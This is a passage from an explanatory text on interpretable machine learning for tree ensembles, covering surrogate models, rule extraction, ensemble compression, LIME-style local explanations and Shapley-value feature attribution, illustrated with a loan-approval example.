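The top score for counterfactuals is believable. People in Piltaver and colleagues' survey found it harder to work out what would change a tree's answer than to follow the tree, so a method that works this out for them should be useful. But a counterfactual can involve a change that an applicant cannot make, such as being younger. Miteloudis and Hatzilygeroudis raise the same concern about rules, and they call for standard tests with people to measure whether recipients can act on an explanation.

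## Can a simpler model stand in for a complex one?

A lender that uses a forest of 500 trees can train a small tree to imitate it and then explain decisions with the small tree. Researchers call such an imitation a surrogate. A global surrogate imitates the forest for every applicant, while a local surrogate does so only for inputs close to one applicant's. Either kind explains the forest only to the extent that its answers match the forest's.

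### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate g and the original model f give the same output:

fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the test inputs, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy uses the same formula with the true outcome yᵢ in place of f(xᵢ). If the forest refuses someone who would have repaid, a surrogate that also refuses them counts as a match when measuring fidelity but as an error when measuring accuracy.

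Two models with the same accuracy can disagree often. When there are two possible outcomes, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. Two models that each get 90 out of 100 cases right agree on all 100 if they make the same ten mistakes, but on only 80 if they have no mistakes in common.

Large gaps between accuracy and fidelity also occur on real data. In *Free Lunch in the Forest*, Emine, Forel and colleagues (2024) tested older methods that shrink an ensemble by discarding trees. One of them, DREP, cut ensembles of 1,000 trees to about 79. Average accuracy over 11 data sets fell from 85.7% to 80.7%, but 14.3% of the decisions changed. In *PINE*, Yajima and Matsui (2026) found that on a set of diabetes records, several such methods kept accuracy close to the original ensemble's but varied widely in fidelity.

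To be useful, a surrogate must be interpretable as well as faithful to the original model. Gonçalves and de Carvalho mention a survey of anomaly detection that recommends XGBoost as a surrogate, although XGBoost itself needs explaining.

### Equal fidelity, different stories

Suppose a black box makes the same decisions as the loan tree, and the lender tries out two surrogates on its 100 past applicants:

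- Surrogate A refuses everyone who missed a payment. It approves the others if they earn at least 40,000.
- Surrogate B approves everyone with a clean payment record. It approves the others only if they have a guarantor and earn at least 40,000.

Surrogates A and B each agree with the black box on 95 of the 100 applicants. Yet a reader of surrogate A would wrongly conclude that a guarantor never helps, and a reader of surrogate B would wrongly conclude that income doesn't matter for people with a clean record.

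Average fidelity also doesn't show which applicants the surrogate gets wrong. Surrogate A's only mistakes are on the five applicants with a missed payment, a guarantor and a high income. Its fidelity for that group is 0%, so the lender would be explaining a refusal to people whose loans it had approved. A lender can catch this by measuring fidelity separately for different groups, and by checking that the surrogate agrees with the complex model about an applicant before showing the explanation.

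That check can still miss errors, because fidelity measures only whether the two models give the same answers, whatever their reasons. The black box and surrogate A both refuse the applicant who missed a payment, has a guarantor and earns 30,000. The reason in surrogate A is the missed payment, although the low income alone guarantees the refusal.

Small trees often score almost equally well. In *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) listed all the trees with a depth of up to three that score within 0.01 of the best one, on a measure that combines errors and size. For FICO, a set of credit records, they found 8,086 trees on average, of which 752 remained after they removed trees that always make the same decisions as another. For COMPAS, 641 remained, fewer than in their earlier study because the new method also accounts for the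 fact that anyone under 30 is under 40. They fitted these trees to recorded outcomes. Surrogates are fitted to a black box's decisions, which contain less noise, so there may be fewer near-ties among them.

### Global surrogate trees

The easiest way to build a surrogate tree is to replace the outcomes in the training data with the forest's decisions and run an ordinary learning program. But the examples soon run short. Ten yes-or-no questions can split the data into 1,024 branches, so 1,000 examples leave about one per branch. Because the forest can label any input, the program can generate more applicants and get the forest's decisions on them.

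Craven and Shavlik used this idea in TREPAN, a program they published in 1996 to explain neural networks. It builds a tree as follows:

1. At each node, it counts the training examples that arrive there. If there are too few, it generates artificial inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path and gets the network's answers for them.
2. It picks the question that best separates the network's answers. The question can take the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?"
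3. It then extends the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf.

A leaf that receives 20% of the inputs and matches the network on 70% of them scores 0.06. A leaf that receives 5% and matches on half of them scores 0.025, so the program splits it later. The order matters because the program stops when the tree reaches a size limit, so it should use the available questions where they correct the most errors.

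"m of n" questions suit a model that decides by vote. The lender's forest of three one-question trees refuses any applicant with at least two of three marks against them. TREPAN could express that rule in a single question, while an ordinary tree needs five.

Breiman and Shang proposed a similar approach for ensembles in the same year, called "born-again trees". According to *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023), they defined the task as finding the tree that best represents a prediction function under a given probability distribution of inputs. The distribution matters because a tree can match a forest on typical applicants but differ from it on unusual ones. A program that draws each feature independently also generates impossible applicants and may waste queries on them.

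Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) use a greedy procedure to build a decision tree that imitates a black-box model. Their program first fits a distribution to the training data, so that the artificial inputs it generates resemble real ones. At each node, it draws new points from the part of the distribution that reaches that node and labels them with the black box. They proved that with enough points, the result approaches the tree that the greedy procedure would build if it had the black box's outputs for the whole distribution. That tree can still disagree with the black box, and Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer note in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) that methods of this kind do not guarantee faithfulness.

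### Extracting rules from a forest

The programs above need only a model's answers. Rule extraction uses the forest's own trees, which already contain thousands of rules. inTrees, a program by Deng that Gonçalves and de Carvalho recommend, turns them into a short list in four steps:

1. **Collect.** It turns every path in every tree into a rule, and records how many training examples the rule covers and how often it is wrong. A forest of 500 trees with 100 leaves each gives 50,000 rules.
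2. **Prune.** It tries removing each condition from a rule and leaves it out if the error rate rises by less than a set amount.
3. **Select.** It treats each rule as a yes-or-no feature (does the rule apply to this example?) and uses a feature-selection method to keep a small set that predicts the outcomes well.
4. **Order.** It puts the rule with the lowest error at the top of the list and prefers the more common rule if there is a tie. It then removes the examples that this rule covers and repeats the step with the rest, until a default answer does at least as well as any remaining rule.

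One path in the original loan tree leads to refusal for applicants who missed a payment, have a guarantor and have an income below 40,000. Without the income condition, the rule would cover ten past applicants and be wrong about five, so that condition stays. Removing the guarantor condition and then the missed-payment condition causes no errors, so both go. The simplified rule is to refuse applicants with an income below 40,000, and it covers 20 of the 100 applicants.

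If the program does the same for the other paths, allows an increase in error of up to five percentage points, and keeps all the resulting rules in step 3, the list becomes:

| Order | Rule | Past applicants it decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no missed payment and income at least 40,000: approve | 45 |
| 2 | missed payment and no guarantor: refuse | 40 |
| 3 | income below 40,000: refuse | 10 |
| 4 | otherwise: approve | 5 |

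This list makes the same decisions as the loan tree, but lists made this way don't always match the original model. Step 2 resembles the procedure that Izza and colleagues use to shorten paths, except that it checks a sample of examples and tolerates some errors, while theirs covers every possible input. If the program counts errors against recorded outcomes, it optimizes the list for accuracy. To make the list imitate the forest, the program should count errors against the forest's decisions instead.

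The order of the rules also matters, because each one applies only if no earlier rule does. The last five applicants get a loan under "otherwise: approve". To learn that the reason is their guarantor and high income, they have to work out what the first three rules exclude.

RULECOSI+ also produces an ordered list, but it works through the ensemble one tree at a time. It combines the rules found so far with those of the next tree and drops conditions and rules that do not improve the result.

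SIRUS, by Bénard and colleagues, is designed to produce more stable rules. It grows its own forest of shallow trees and allows only a few fixed thresholds for each feature, so that the same path can appear in many trees. It keeps the paths that appear in more than a chosen share of the trees and averages the outputs of the resulting rules. A small change in the data alters these shares only slightly, so the rules tend to stay the same. But each prediction combines several rules, so a single rule doesn't explain it. Because SIRUS grows its own forest, it is better suited to replacing the lender's model than to explaining it.

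### A single tree with exactly the same decisions

Vidal and colleagues revived the name "born-again tree" for the stricter task of finding the smallest tree that makes the same predictions as an ensemble on every possible input.

Their method relies on an ensemble having a limited number of thresholds. If a forest compares income only with 20,000 and 40,000, all incomes between the two have the same effect. The thresholds therefore divide the possible inputs into cells, and every input in a cell gets the same decision. If feature j has hⱼ thresholds, the number of cells is the product of (hⱼ + 1) over all features.

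The program then looks for the best way to divide the cells with questions. For any block of cells R, the smallest possible depth D(R) is:

- 0, if all cells in R have the same decision;
- otherwise, the lowest value of 1 + max(D(R₁), D(R₂)) over all questions that split R into R₁ and R₂.

It stores the result for each block to avoid solving the same one twice, and it skips questions that cannot improve on the best depth found so far.

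The lender's forest of three one-question trees has one threshold per feature, counting the presence of a guarantor as a threshold, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. The best single tree has a depth of three and six leaves. It can test income first and then missed payments. If both results favor approval or both favor refusal, that is the decision. Otherwise, the tree checks for a guarantor. The applicant with a low income, a missed payment and a guarantor is now refused after the first two tests, on a single path that combines the two votes that decided the case.

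The number of cells grows quickly for larger models. Ten features with nine thresholds each give ten billion cells and about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ blocks. The problem is NP-hard, and the program's running time rises exponentially with the number of features.

Vidal and colleagues tested the method on forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves:

| Data set | Leaves in the whole forest | Smallest exact tree | Tree after pruning |
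|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 36 |
| COMPAS (rearrests) | 47 | 37 | 31 |
| FICO (credit) | 47 | 39 | 16 |
| HTRU2 (pulsar signals) | 43 | 12 | 13 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 54 | 170 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 22 |
| Average | 51 | 227 | 33 |

For three of the six data sets, the exact tree has fewer leaves than the whole forest. For breast cancer, it has almost fifteen times as many as the forest. Even the trees with 37 and 39 leaves are much larger than the ones in Piltaver and colleagues' survey, which had 3 to 11 leaves, and they imitate forests that are tiny by normal standards. Finding the exact tree with the fewest leaves took about four minutes on average, and 23 minutes for breast cancer. A faster version took 0.28 seconds and produced trees that were still exact but had 20% more leaves.

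Much of the trees' size comes from cells that contain no training examples, including impossible ones such as a pregnant man, so Vidal and colleagues removed every question that had no examples on one side. They started from the trees with the least depth, which is why the pruned tree for HTRU2 has slightly more leaves than the smallest exact one. Pruning cut the average size to 33 leaves and hardly changed accuracy (80.3% against 80.4%).

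The pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest on every input. It still agrees with the forest on every training example, because pruning removes only branches that no training example follows, but a new applicant with an unusual combination of values may get a different answer. Vidal and colleagues report the pruned trees' accuracy but not their fidelity to the forest, so their results do not show how often the two disagree.

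### Smaller ensembles with the same decisions

Another option is to keep the ensemble but make it smaller. In the earlier example, one tree votes on income and the other two always vote opposite ways on the guarantor, so the lender can delete those two without changing any decision.

Emine and colleagues automated this in a program called FIPE, which alternates between two steps:

1. It gives the trees new weights that preserve the ensemble's decisions on a list of inputs and, as far as possible, reduce the weights of unnecessary trees to zero.
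2. It searches all possible inputs for one where the old and new ensembles disagree. If it finds any, it adds them to the list and returns to step 1. If none exists, the new ensemble is an exact replacement.

The tests mainly used AdaBoost, an early form of boosting that adds up weighted votes. On average, 79 of an ensemble's 1,000 trees were enough to preserve every decision. Only 13 trees were enough for COMPAS and 18 for FICO, probably in part because these data sets have 12 and 17 features, all yes-or-no. The FICO ensemble took 24 minutes to shrink, and one for electricity prices took more than seven hours.

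McTavish and colleagues preserve the predicted probabilities as well as the decisions. They first merge all trees that always give the same answer as each other and add up their weights. If an ensemble contained both the original and the smaller loan tree, they would keep only one. They then replace each remaining tree with its smallest equivalent, which for the loan tree has four leaves instead of five. On AdaBoost ensembles of 100 trees this took less than a second, but the share of leaves removed varied from 80% for COMPAS to 22% for FICO and 3% for a set of breast cancer records.

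Yajima and Matsui get smaller ensembles by preserving every decision for typical inputs but not for the rest. They score how typical an input is by how often its values occur together in the training data, and set a cut-off so that a future input should count as typical with a probability of at least 1 − α. Decisions may change for the other inputs, which include contradictory combinations such as a person with preschool education and 13.5 years of schooling, or a defendant with both no prior offences and more than three.

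*PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) also ignores inputs on which the original ensemble was nearly undecided. It creates new trees before it prunes. To do this, it finds the inputs whose decisions are hardest to preserve, gives them more weight, and trains a new tree on them. One new tree can sometimes replace several old ones.

| Method | Original ensemble | What remains | What stays the same |
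|---|---|---|---|
| FIPE | 1,000 trees, average of 11 data sets | 79 trees | every decision |
| McTavish and colleagues | 100 trees, COMPAS | 20% of the leaves | every decision and probability |
| PINE | 30 trees, average of 12 data sets | 10 to 17 trees | decisions on typical inputs |
| PACE, strict | 100 trees, FICO | 58 trees | every decision |
| PACE, relaxed | 100 trees, FICO | 3 trees | decisions with a clear margin |

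The PINE result with ten trees uses α = 0.8, which guarantees only a 20% chance that the decision on a new input stays the same. Measured fidelity was much higher, at 99.15%. The trees in that experiment had a depth of two. At a depth of five, the program could remove almost nothing for half of the data sets.

An ensemble of 79 trees is still too large for a person to read, but exact explanations are easier to compute for a smaller ensemble. The three trees that remain for FICO have at most four leaves each, so there are at most 4³ = 64 combinations of leaves to check, compared with up to about 8 × 10³⁴ for 58 such trees.

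Under the relaxed version, the small ensemble may give the opposite answer to the original model in close cases, which is a drawback for a lender that wants to explain decisions it has already made. Akkerman and colleagues argue that close decisions are partly arbitrary, because an equally accurate model might well have made them differently. But an applicant who narrowly missed out on a loan has a particularly good reason to ask why. The problem does not arise if the lender uses the small ensemble to make the decisions in the first place.

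### Imitating a model near one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME in 2016 for cases where one simple model cannot imitate a black box everywhere. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, describe its four steps, shown here for the loan applicant who missed a payment, has a guarantor and earns 30,000:

1. **Simplify.** LIME describes inputs with yes-or-no features. For each of the applicant's three facts, 1 means that it stays as it is and 0 means that it changes, so the applicant is (1, 1, 1).
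2. **Sample.** It draws random lists of ones and zeros, turns each into an application, and gets the model's output.
3. **Weight.** It gives each sample the weight √exp(−(d/w)²), where d is the distance from the applicant and w sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. **Fit.** It fits a linear model that minimises the weighted sum of squared differences from the black box, preferably with few features. The coefficients are the explanation.

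With cosine distance, a common choice, and the default w = 0.25, a sample with one changed fact gets a weight of 0.76 and a sample with two gets 0.24.

If the model makes the same decisions as the loan tree, there are only eight combinations to sample. A linear model fitted to all eight with equal weights gives these coefficients for a refusal: +0.75 for the low income, +0.25 for the missed payment and −0.25 for the guarantor. If w is so small that only changes to a single fact count, the coefficients are 1, 0 and 0. In the second explanation, only income matters, while in the first, the missed payment also contributes to the refusal. Both are calculated correctly but answer different questions, because the missed payment affects the decision only if the applicant has a higher income and no guarantor.

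LIME's explanation also depends on the random sample. The missed payment gets a nonzero coefficient only because of one combination, a high income with a missed payment and no guarantor. If the sample omits that combination, LIME gives coefficients of 1, 0 and 0 even with equal weights. With 20 random draws, the chance of missing it is (7/8)²⁰, or about 7%. More draws solve the problem for three features, but 30 yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations, and no practical sample covers more than a tiny part of them. Two runs for the same applicant can therefore produce different explanations. A lender can repeat the run to see how much the coefficients vary, but stable coefficients can still be misleading.

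A linear model also assumes that each fact has the same effect whatever the others are. For an applicant with a high income, a missed payment and no guarantor, the equally weighted model above gives a score of 0.5, while the loan tree's result is a clear refusal. Sokol and Flach found a similar problem with a neural network that recognised a dog in a photo with 83% probability. LIME gave the two most important parts of the photo coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3. When they blurred out everything except the most important part, the probability was 77%, and restoring the second part raised it by only four points. When they hid the rest of the photo with black instead of each part's average colour, the network's top answer changed to another breed.

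Three methods replace the linear model with rules or a tree.

**LORE**, by Guidotti and colleagues, trains a decision tree on artificial inputs near the applicant. To get both approvals and refusals in the sample, it generates the inputs with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters inputs and keeps the most suitable ones. The applicant's path through the tree is the explanation, and nearby paths to the other decision show what would have to change. If LORE recovered the smaller loan tree, the refused applicant would get the rule "refuse if income is below 40,000" and learn that they would be approved with an income of at least 40,000, as long as they kept the guarantor.

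**Anchors**, a later method by the inventors of LIME, looks for a rule that is almost always enough to determine the decision. A rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same decision as the applicant, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy it. The program estimates precision from samples, drops rules whose precision is probably below a required level, such as 95%, and favors the remaining rule with the highest coverage. The rule it finds is a sample-based version of the probabilistic sufficient reasons that Bassan and colleagues studied.

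The required precision can change which rule the applicant is given. Suppose the program draws its samples from the lender's 100 past applicants. The rule "income below 40,000" has 100% precision and 20% coverage, while "missed a payment" has 90% precision and 50% coverage. If the lender requires 95% precision, the refused applicant is given the income rule. At 90%, both rules qualify, and the applicant is given the missed-payment rule because its coverage is higher.

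**LIMEtree**, by Sokol and Flach, keeps LIME's sampling but fits a regression tree, which can predict the probabilities of several outcomes at once. LIME needs a separate linear model for each outcome. One tree can provide a diagram, a ranking of the features, a rule for the case, similar examples, answers to "what if" questions and counterfactuals. These explanations do not contradict each other because they all come from the same tree.

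Sokol and Flach show that the tree can match the black box perfectly under certain conditions. The d yes-or-no features have only 2ᵈ combinations, so a tree with enough leaves can give each combination its own answer. Eight leaves are always enough for the three loan features, but the 11 parts of the dog photo could require 2,048. The match covers only the simplified features, so if "income changes" always means 50,000 in the sample, even a perfect tree cannot show where the threshold lies.

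### Training a small tree from the start

A lender can avoid surrogates if a readable model predicts well enough to be used for the decisions. Programs for optimal trees minimise the same sum as cost-complexity pruning, the error rate plus a penalty for each leaf, but they look for the best of all possible trees rather than the best subtree of one. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the original loan tree scores 0.05 and the smaller one 0.04, so the program finds the improvement that the greedy procedure missed. It uses lower bounds to avoid trying every tree. Once it has the tree that scores 0.04, it can discard any unfinished tree whose completed leaves already get five of the 100 past applicants wrong, since adding questions elsewhere cannot bring the score below 0.05.

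Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that several studies found optimal trees a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones. But they conclude that single trees of either kind are rarely competitive on complex tasks, where forests and boosted trees still dominate.

The difference is often small on the simpler data sets that researchers use to study explanations. The table compares the pruned born-again trees of Vidal and colleagues with the 100-tree AdaBoost ensembles that Emine and colleagues trained on the same data.

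| Data set | Leaves in the single tree | Accuracy of the single tree | Accuracy of AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 36 | 94.6% | 95.3% |
| COMPAS | 31 | 66.0% | 66.7% |
| FICO | 16 | 69.7% | 71.5% |
| HTRU2 | 13 | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Pima | 79 | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Seeds | 22 | 79.0% | 89.1% |

The comparison is rough because the two teams split the data differently and because the single trees were built to reproduce small forests, whereas an optimal-tree program would fit the outcomes directly. The second difference probably explains the large gap for Seeds, where the forest itself also scored only 79.0%. On the other five data sets, the gap is less than two percentage points.

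The gap between simple and complex models tends to be small when the data contain few additional patterns for a complex model to use. On HTRU2, a few questions are enough to identify nearly all the pulsars. On COMPAS, even the ensemble is wrong about a third of the time, which suggests that the recorded features are weak predictors of rearrest. McTavish and colleagues cite research showing that simple models are most likely to compete with black boxes when many different models perform nearly as well as the best one on a data set. A lender can measure the gap on its own records by training both kinds of model. On FICO, the simpler model makes about 18 more wrong predictions per 1,000 applicants, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much the mistakes cost.

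Some decisions are simple to state but need a large tree. A rule that refuses anyone with at least five of ten warning signs needs a tree with 462 leaves. A decision diagram, which is like a tree except that branches can rejoin, needs only 30 questions for the same rule because it records only the number of signs found so far, not which ones. Vidal and Ferry describe programs that learn optimal decision diagrams. An applicant would find the sentence "you have five of the ten warning signs" clearer than the tree or the diagram.

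## How is a prediction divided among the input features?

A lender can also keep its forest unchanged and use feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The explanation stays short even for a very large model, because an applicant with three features gets three numbers whether the lender uses one tree or 500. The older attribution methods describe the model as a whole, and the main method for single predictions builds on one of them.

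### Which features matter to the whole model?

A program can compute one measure, split gain, while it learns a tree. Each question in the tree reduces the impurity of the groups it creates. The program adds up these reductions for each feature, weighting each one by the share of training examples that reach the question. In the original loan tree, missed payments account for 0.32 of the total reduction of 0.5, income for 0.14 and the guarantor for 0.04. In the smaller tree, which makes the same decisions, the figures are 0.289, 0.125 and 0.086. The guarantor's importance more than doubles only because the questions come in a different order. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, add that gain is biased in ordinary ensembles, whose trees are built greedily.

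Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced with random forests, depends only on the model's answers. A program shuffles the values of one feature among the cases and measures how much the error rises:

VIⱼ = Σ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

Here L is the error on one case, and xᵢ′ is case i with a shuffled value for feature j. Both loan trees classify all 100 past applicants correctly. On average, shuffling missed payments causes 33 errors, shuffling income 18 and shuffling guarantors 10. A low income guarantees a refusal, but income comes second because 80 of the 100 applicants have a high income and usually receive another high income in the shuffle.

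Partial dependence shows the direction of an effect as well as its size. The program gives every case the same value x for feature j and averages the outputs:

PDⱼ(x) = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ with feature j set to x)

The loan tree would approve 60 of the 100 applicants if they all had a high income, and none if they all had a low income. It would approve 80 if they all had a guarantor, and 45 if none did. Averaging over applicants can hide large differences between them. For example, the tree refuses the 40 applicants who have a missed payment and no guarantor, whatever their income. An individual conditional expectation plot shows this by drawing a separate line for each applicant.

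### What correlated features do to these measures

If the lender records both yearly income and monthly salary, shuffling one of them can create applicants who earn 100,000 a year and 1,000 a month. The forest's training data included no such applicants, so its predictions for them are unreliable, yet the resulting errors count as evidence that the shuffled feature is important. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes sex and pregnancy, where shuffling produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women.

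Hooker and Mentch tested how correlated features affect importance rankings. They used artificial data with ten features, where the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, so a good measure should rank those five equally. When all features were independent, the measure did so for random forests, neural networks and linear regression. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked that pair above the other three for forests and networks, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The ranking for linear regression was still correct. The distortion therefore occurs only when features are correlated and the model is flexible, a combination Hooker and Mentch call very common. Partial dependence has the same weakness, because it also combines feature values that never occur together.

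*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) finds another cause in the training, which tends to select correlated features. It proposes shuffling a feature only among cases that are similar in the features it correlates with. Hooker and Mentch also suggest removing the feature and retraining the model, which avoids impossible cases but measures whether other features can replace the removed one. A model retrained without yearly income can use monthly salary instead, and vice versa, so neither feature seems to matter.

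Correlation can also make permutation importance too low when different combinations of features lead to the same prediction, as *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* points out. If half the trees use yearly income and the other half use monthly salary, shuffling either feature leaves half the trees unaffected.

The purpose of the analysis determines whether a high score for correlated features is an error. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* notes that such scores can help geneticists, because a group of correlated markers may point to the variant that matters. A lender deciding which data to collect has more reason to worry, since it may pay for two features that carry the same information.

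### The Shapley value on the loan example

None of these measures explains why one applicant was refused. The usual tool for that is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among cooperating players. In an explanation, the features are the players, and the proceeds are the difference between the model's output for one applicant and its average output.

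The calculation needs a value function v(S), which gives the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known. Take the applicant who missed a payment, has a guarantor and earns 30,000. Count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and assume for now that the three yes-or-no features are independent and that both answers are equally likely. The loan tree approves three of the eight possible applicants, so its average output is 3/8, or 9/24. The other values are:

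| What is known about the applicant | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| nothing | 9/24 |
| missed payment | 6/24 |
| guarantor | 12/24 |
| missed payment and guarantor | 12/24 |
| low income, with or without the other facts | 0 |

The Shapley value of feature i is a weighted average of the changes it makes when added to each set S of other features:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

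With three features, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it contains one feature and 1/3 when it contains two. For income, in units of 1/24, this gives (0 − 9)/3 + (0 − 6)/6 + (0 − 12)/6 + (0 − 12)/3 = −10.

The same numbers come from revealing the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the changes. In units of 1/24:

| Order | Income | Missed payment | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
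| income, missed payment, guarantor | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| income, guarantor, missed payment | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| missed payment, income, guarantor | −6 | −3 | 0 |
| missed payment, guarantor, income | −12 | −3 | +6 |
| guarantor, income, missed payment | −12 | 0 | +3 |
| guarantor, missed payment, income | −12 | 0 | +3 |
| **Average** | **−10** | **−1** | **+2** |

Income therefore receives −10/24, the missed payment −1/24 and the guarantor +2/24. Added to the average of 9/24, they give 0, the applicant's output.

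Lundberg and colleagues defend the Shapley value with a uniqueness theorem. For a given value function v, it is the only method that adds up contributions and has three properties: the contributions sum to the output, a feature that never changes v gets zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every set as before. The theorem doesn't determine which value function to use, and that choice matters a great deal.

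### How TreeSHAP avoids listing every set

The formula requires listing every set of features, which is impractical for most models. Before TreeSHAP, a shortcut by Saabas used only the order of the questions on the applicant's path, giving each feature the change in approval rate at its question. For the lender's 100 past applicants, the approval rate starts at 50%. Along the path in the original tree, it falls to 10% with the missed payment, returns to 50% with the guarantor and drops to 0% with the low income. The shortcut therefore gives −40 points to the missed payment, +40 to the guarantor and −50 to income. In the smaller tree, income comes first and gets all of the −50. Lundberg and colleagues show that a feature's value under this shortcut can fall even when the model starts to depend more on that feature.

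TreeSHAP, their replacement, averages over all orders without listing them. A program can find v(S) for a single set by walking down the tree. At a question about a known feature, it follows the applicant's answer. At any other question, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training examples took each. Repeating this for every set takes time that grows with TLM2ᴹ, for T trees with up to L leaves and M features.

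TreeSHAP handles all the sets in a single pass through each tree:

1. On the way down, it keeps a record of what share of the sets of each size reaches the current node. It needs separate figures for each size because the Shapley formula weights sets by size.
2. At each question, sets that include the feature continue only along the applicant's branch. Sets that leave it out go both ways, in proportion to the training examples.
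3. At a leaf, it removes each feature on the path from the record in turn, which shows how much knowing that feature changed the leaf's share. It multiplies the difference by the leaf's output and adds the result to the feature's total.

A feature that does not appear on the path to a leaf gets no credit from that leaf. In trees of depth D, each leaf therefore has at most D features to process, and each feature takes at most about D steps. The total running time is O(TLD²). For 500 trees with 100 leaves each, a depth of 10 and 30 features, that is on the order of five million steps, compared with more than 10¹⁵ for the direct method.

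### Two versions of TreeSHAP

The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP weights branches by the number of training examples. The interventional version replaces the unknown features with values from each of a set of background cases and averages the outputs. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that the interventional version's value function is partial dependence extended to sets of features.

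With the lender's 100 past applicants as data, the versions give the refused applicant these values, which add up to −0.50 before rounding:

| Version | Income | Missed payment | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, original tree | −0.47 | −0.17 | +0.13 |
| Path-dependent, smaller tree | −0.59 | −0.13 | +0.21 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.59 | −0.12 | +0.21 |

The two trees make identical decisions, but the path-dependent version ranks the missed payment above the guarantor in one and below it in the other. The rankings differ because this version gets a different approval rate from each tree when only the guarantor is known. It gets 80% from the smaller tree and 70% from the original. The interventional version uses 80%, because 80% of past applicants have a high income and would be approved if every applicant had a guarantor. The 70% happens to be the approval rate among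 the 20 applicants who really had a guarantor. They have lower incomes than the rest, so the original tree's figure mixes the effect of a guarantor with the effect of income.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) gives another pair of equivalent trees with different path-dependent values. Liu and colleagues prove that when features are correlated, these values can remain wrong as estimates of the interventional values, however much data the program has. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, acknowledge the problem but report that the path-dependent version is still the most widely used because it takes little computation. The interventional version takes O(TRL) time for R background cases, and Lundberg and colleagues used 200 cases.

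The interventional version also has a weakness: it evaluates the model on the same impossible combinations of feature values as permutation importance. The alternative, a conditional value function, averages only over cases that share the known facts. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the features are independent. Liu and colleagues prefer the interventional version because it is easier to interpret. That is a good reason for a lender explaining what its own model does, since having a guarantor should not count against an applicant in the explanation just because other applicants with guarantors have low incomes.

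### Faster algorithms in 2026

New algorithms replace the sum over sets with an integral. Suppose each of the other facts is known with probability t. In the first loan example, the missed payment changes the approval rate by −3/24 if neither income nor the guarantor is known, and otherwise has no effect. The probability that neither is known is (1 − t)², which averages 1/3 over all t from 0 to 1, so the missed payment's share is −1/24, as before.

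For a tree, the quantity to average is always a polynomial in t, and a standard method, Gauss–Legendre quadrature, finds its exact average from a few well-chosen values of t. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) uses this method to avoid the rounding errors of Linear TreeSHAP, an earlier fast algorithm. Linear TreeSHAP's errors were up to 10¹⁵ times larger. Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight values of t are enough for the precision of standard software, even in very deep trees. On 12 test models, their program ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on ordinary processors, and it has replaced TreeSHAP in the code of XGBoost. It still computes path-dependent values, which depend on the shape of the tree.

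For interventional values, *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set the largest acceptable error in advance, then calculates how many values of t are enough. Liu and colleagues' program, FastPD, processes the background cases once and reuses the results for every applicant.

### Why a score is easy to divide and a vote is hard

TreeSHAP quickly computes Shapley values for the sum or average of the trees' outputs, for ensembles of any size. Bassan and colleagues proved that computing Shapley values is #P-hard when the output being explained is instead the ensemble's final decision after a vote.

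When a model adds up the outputs of its trees, a program can compute the Shapley values for each tree separately and add them, because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. This shortcut isn't available when the trees decide by majority vote. Even the first step, computing the average decision when no feature is known, requires counting how many of all possible inputs win a majority of the trees' votes.

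The lender's forest of three one-question trees is small enough to calculate both by hand, again assuming that the facts are independent and each is equally likely to be true or false.

| Output to explain | Average | This applicant | Income | Missed payment | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes for approval | 1/2 | 1/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 | +1/6 |
| Decision by majority | 1/2 | 0 | −1/3 | −1/3 | +1/6 |

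The three facts have equally large effects on the share of votes, but each of the two facts against the applicant has twice as large an effect on the decision as the guarantor. Likewise, a lender that runs TreeSHAP on a boosted model learns what moved the score, which may differ from what put the applicant below the threshold.

### Credit for facts that did not decide the case

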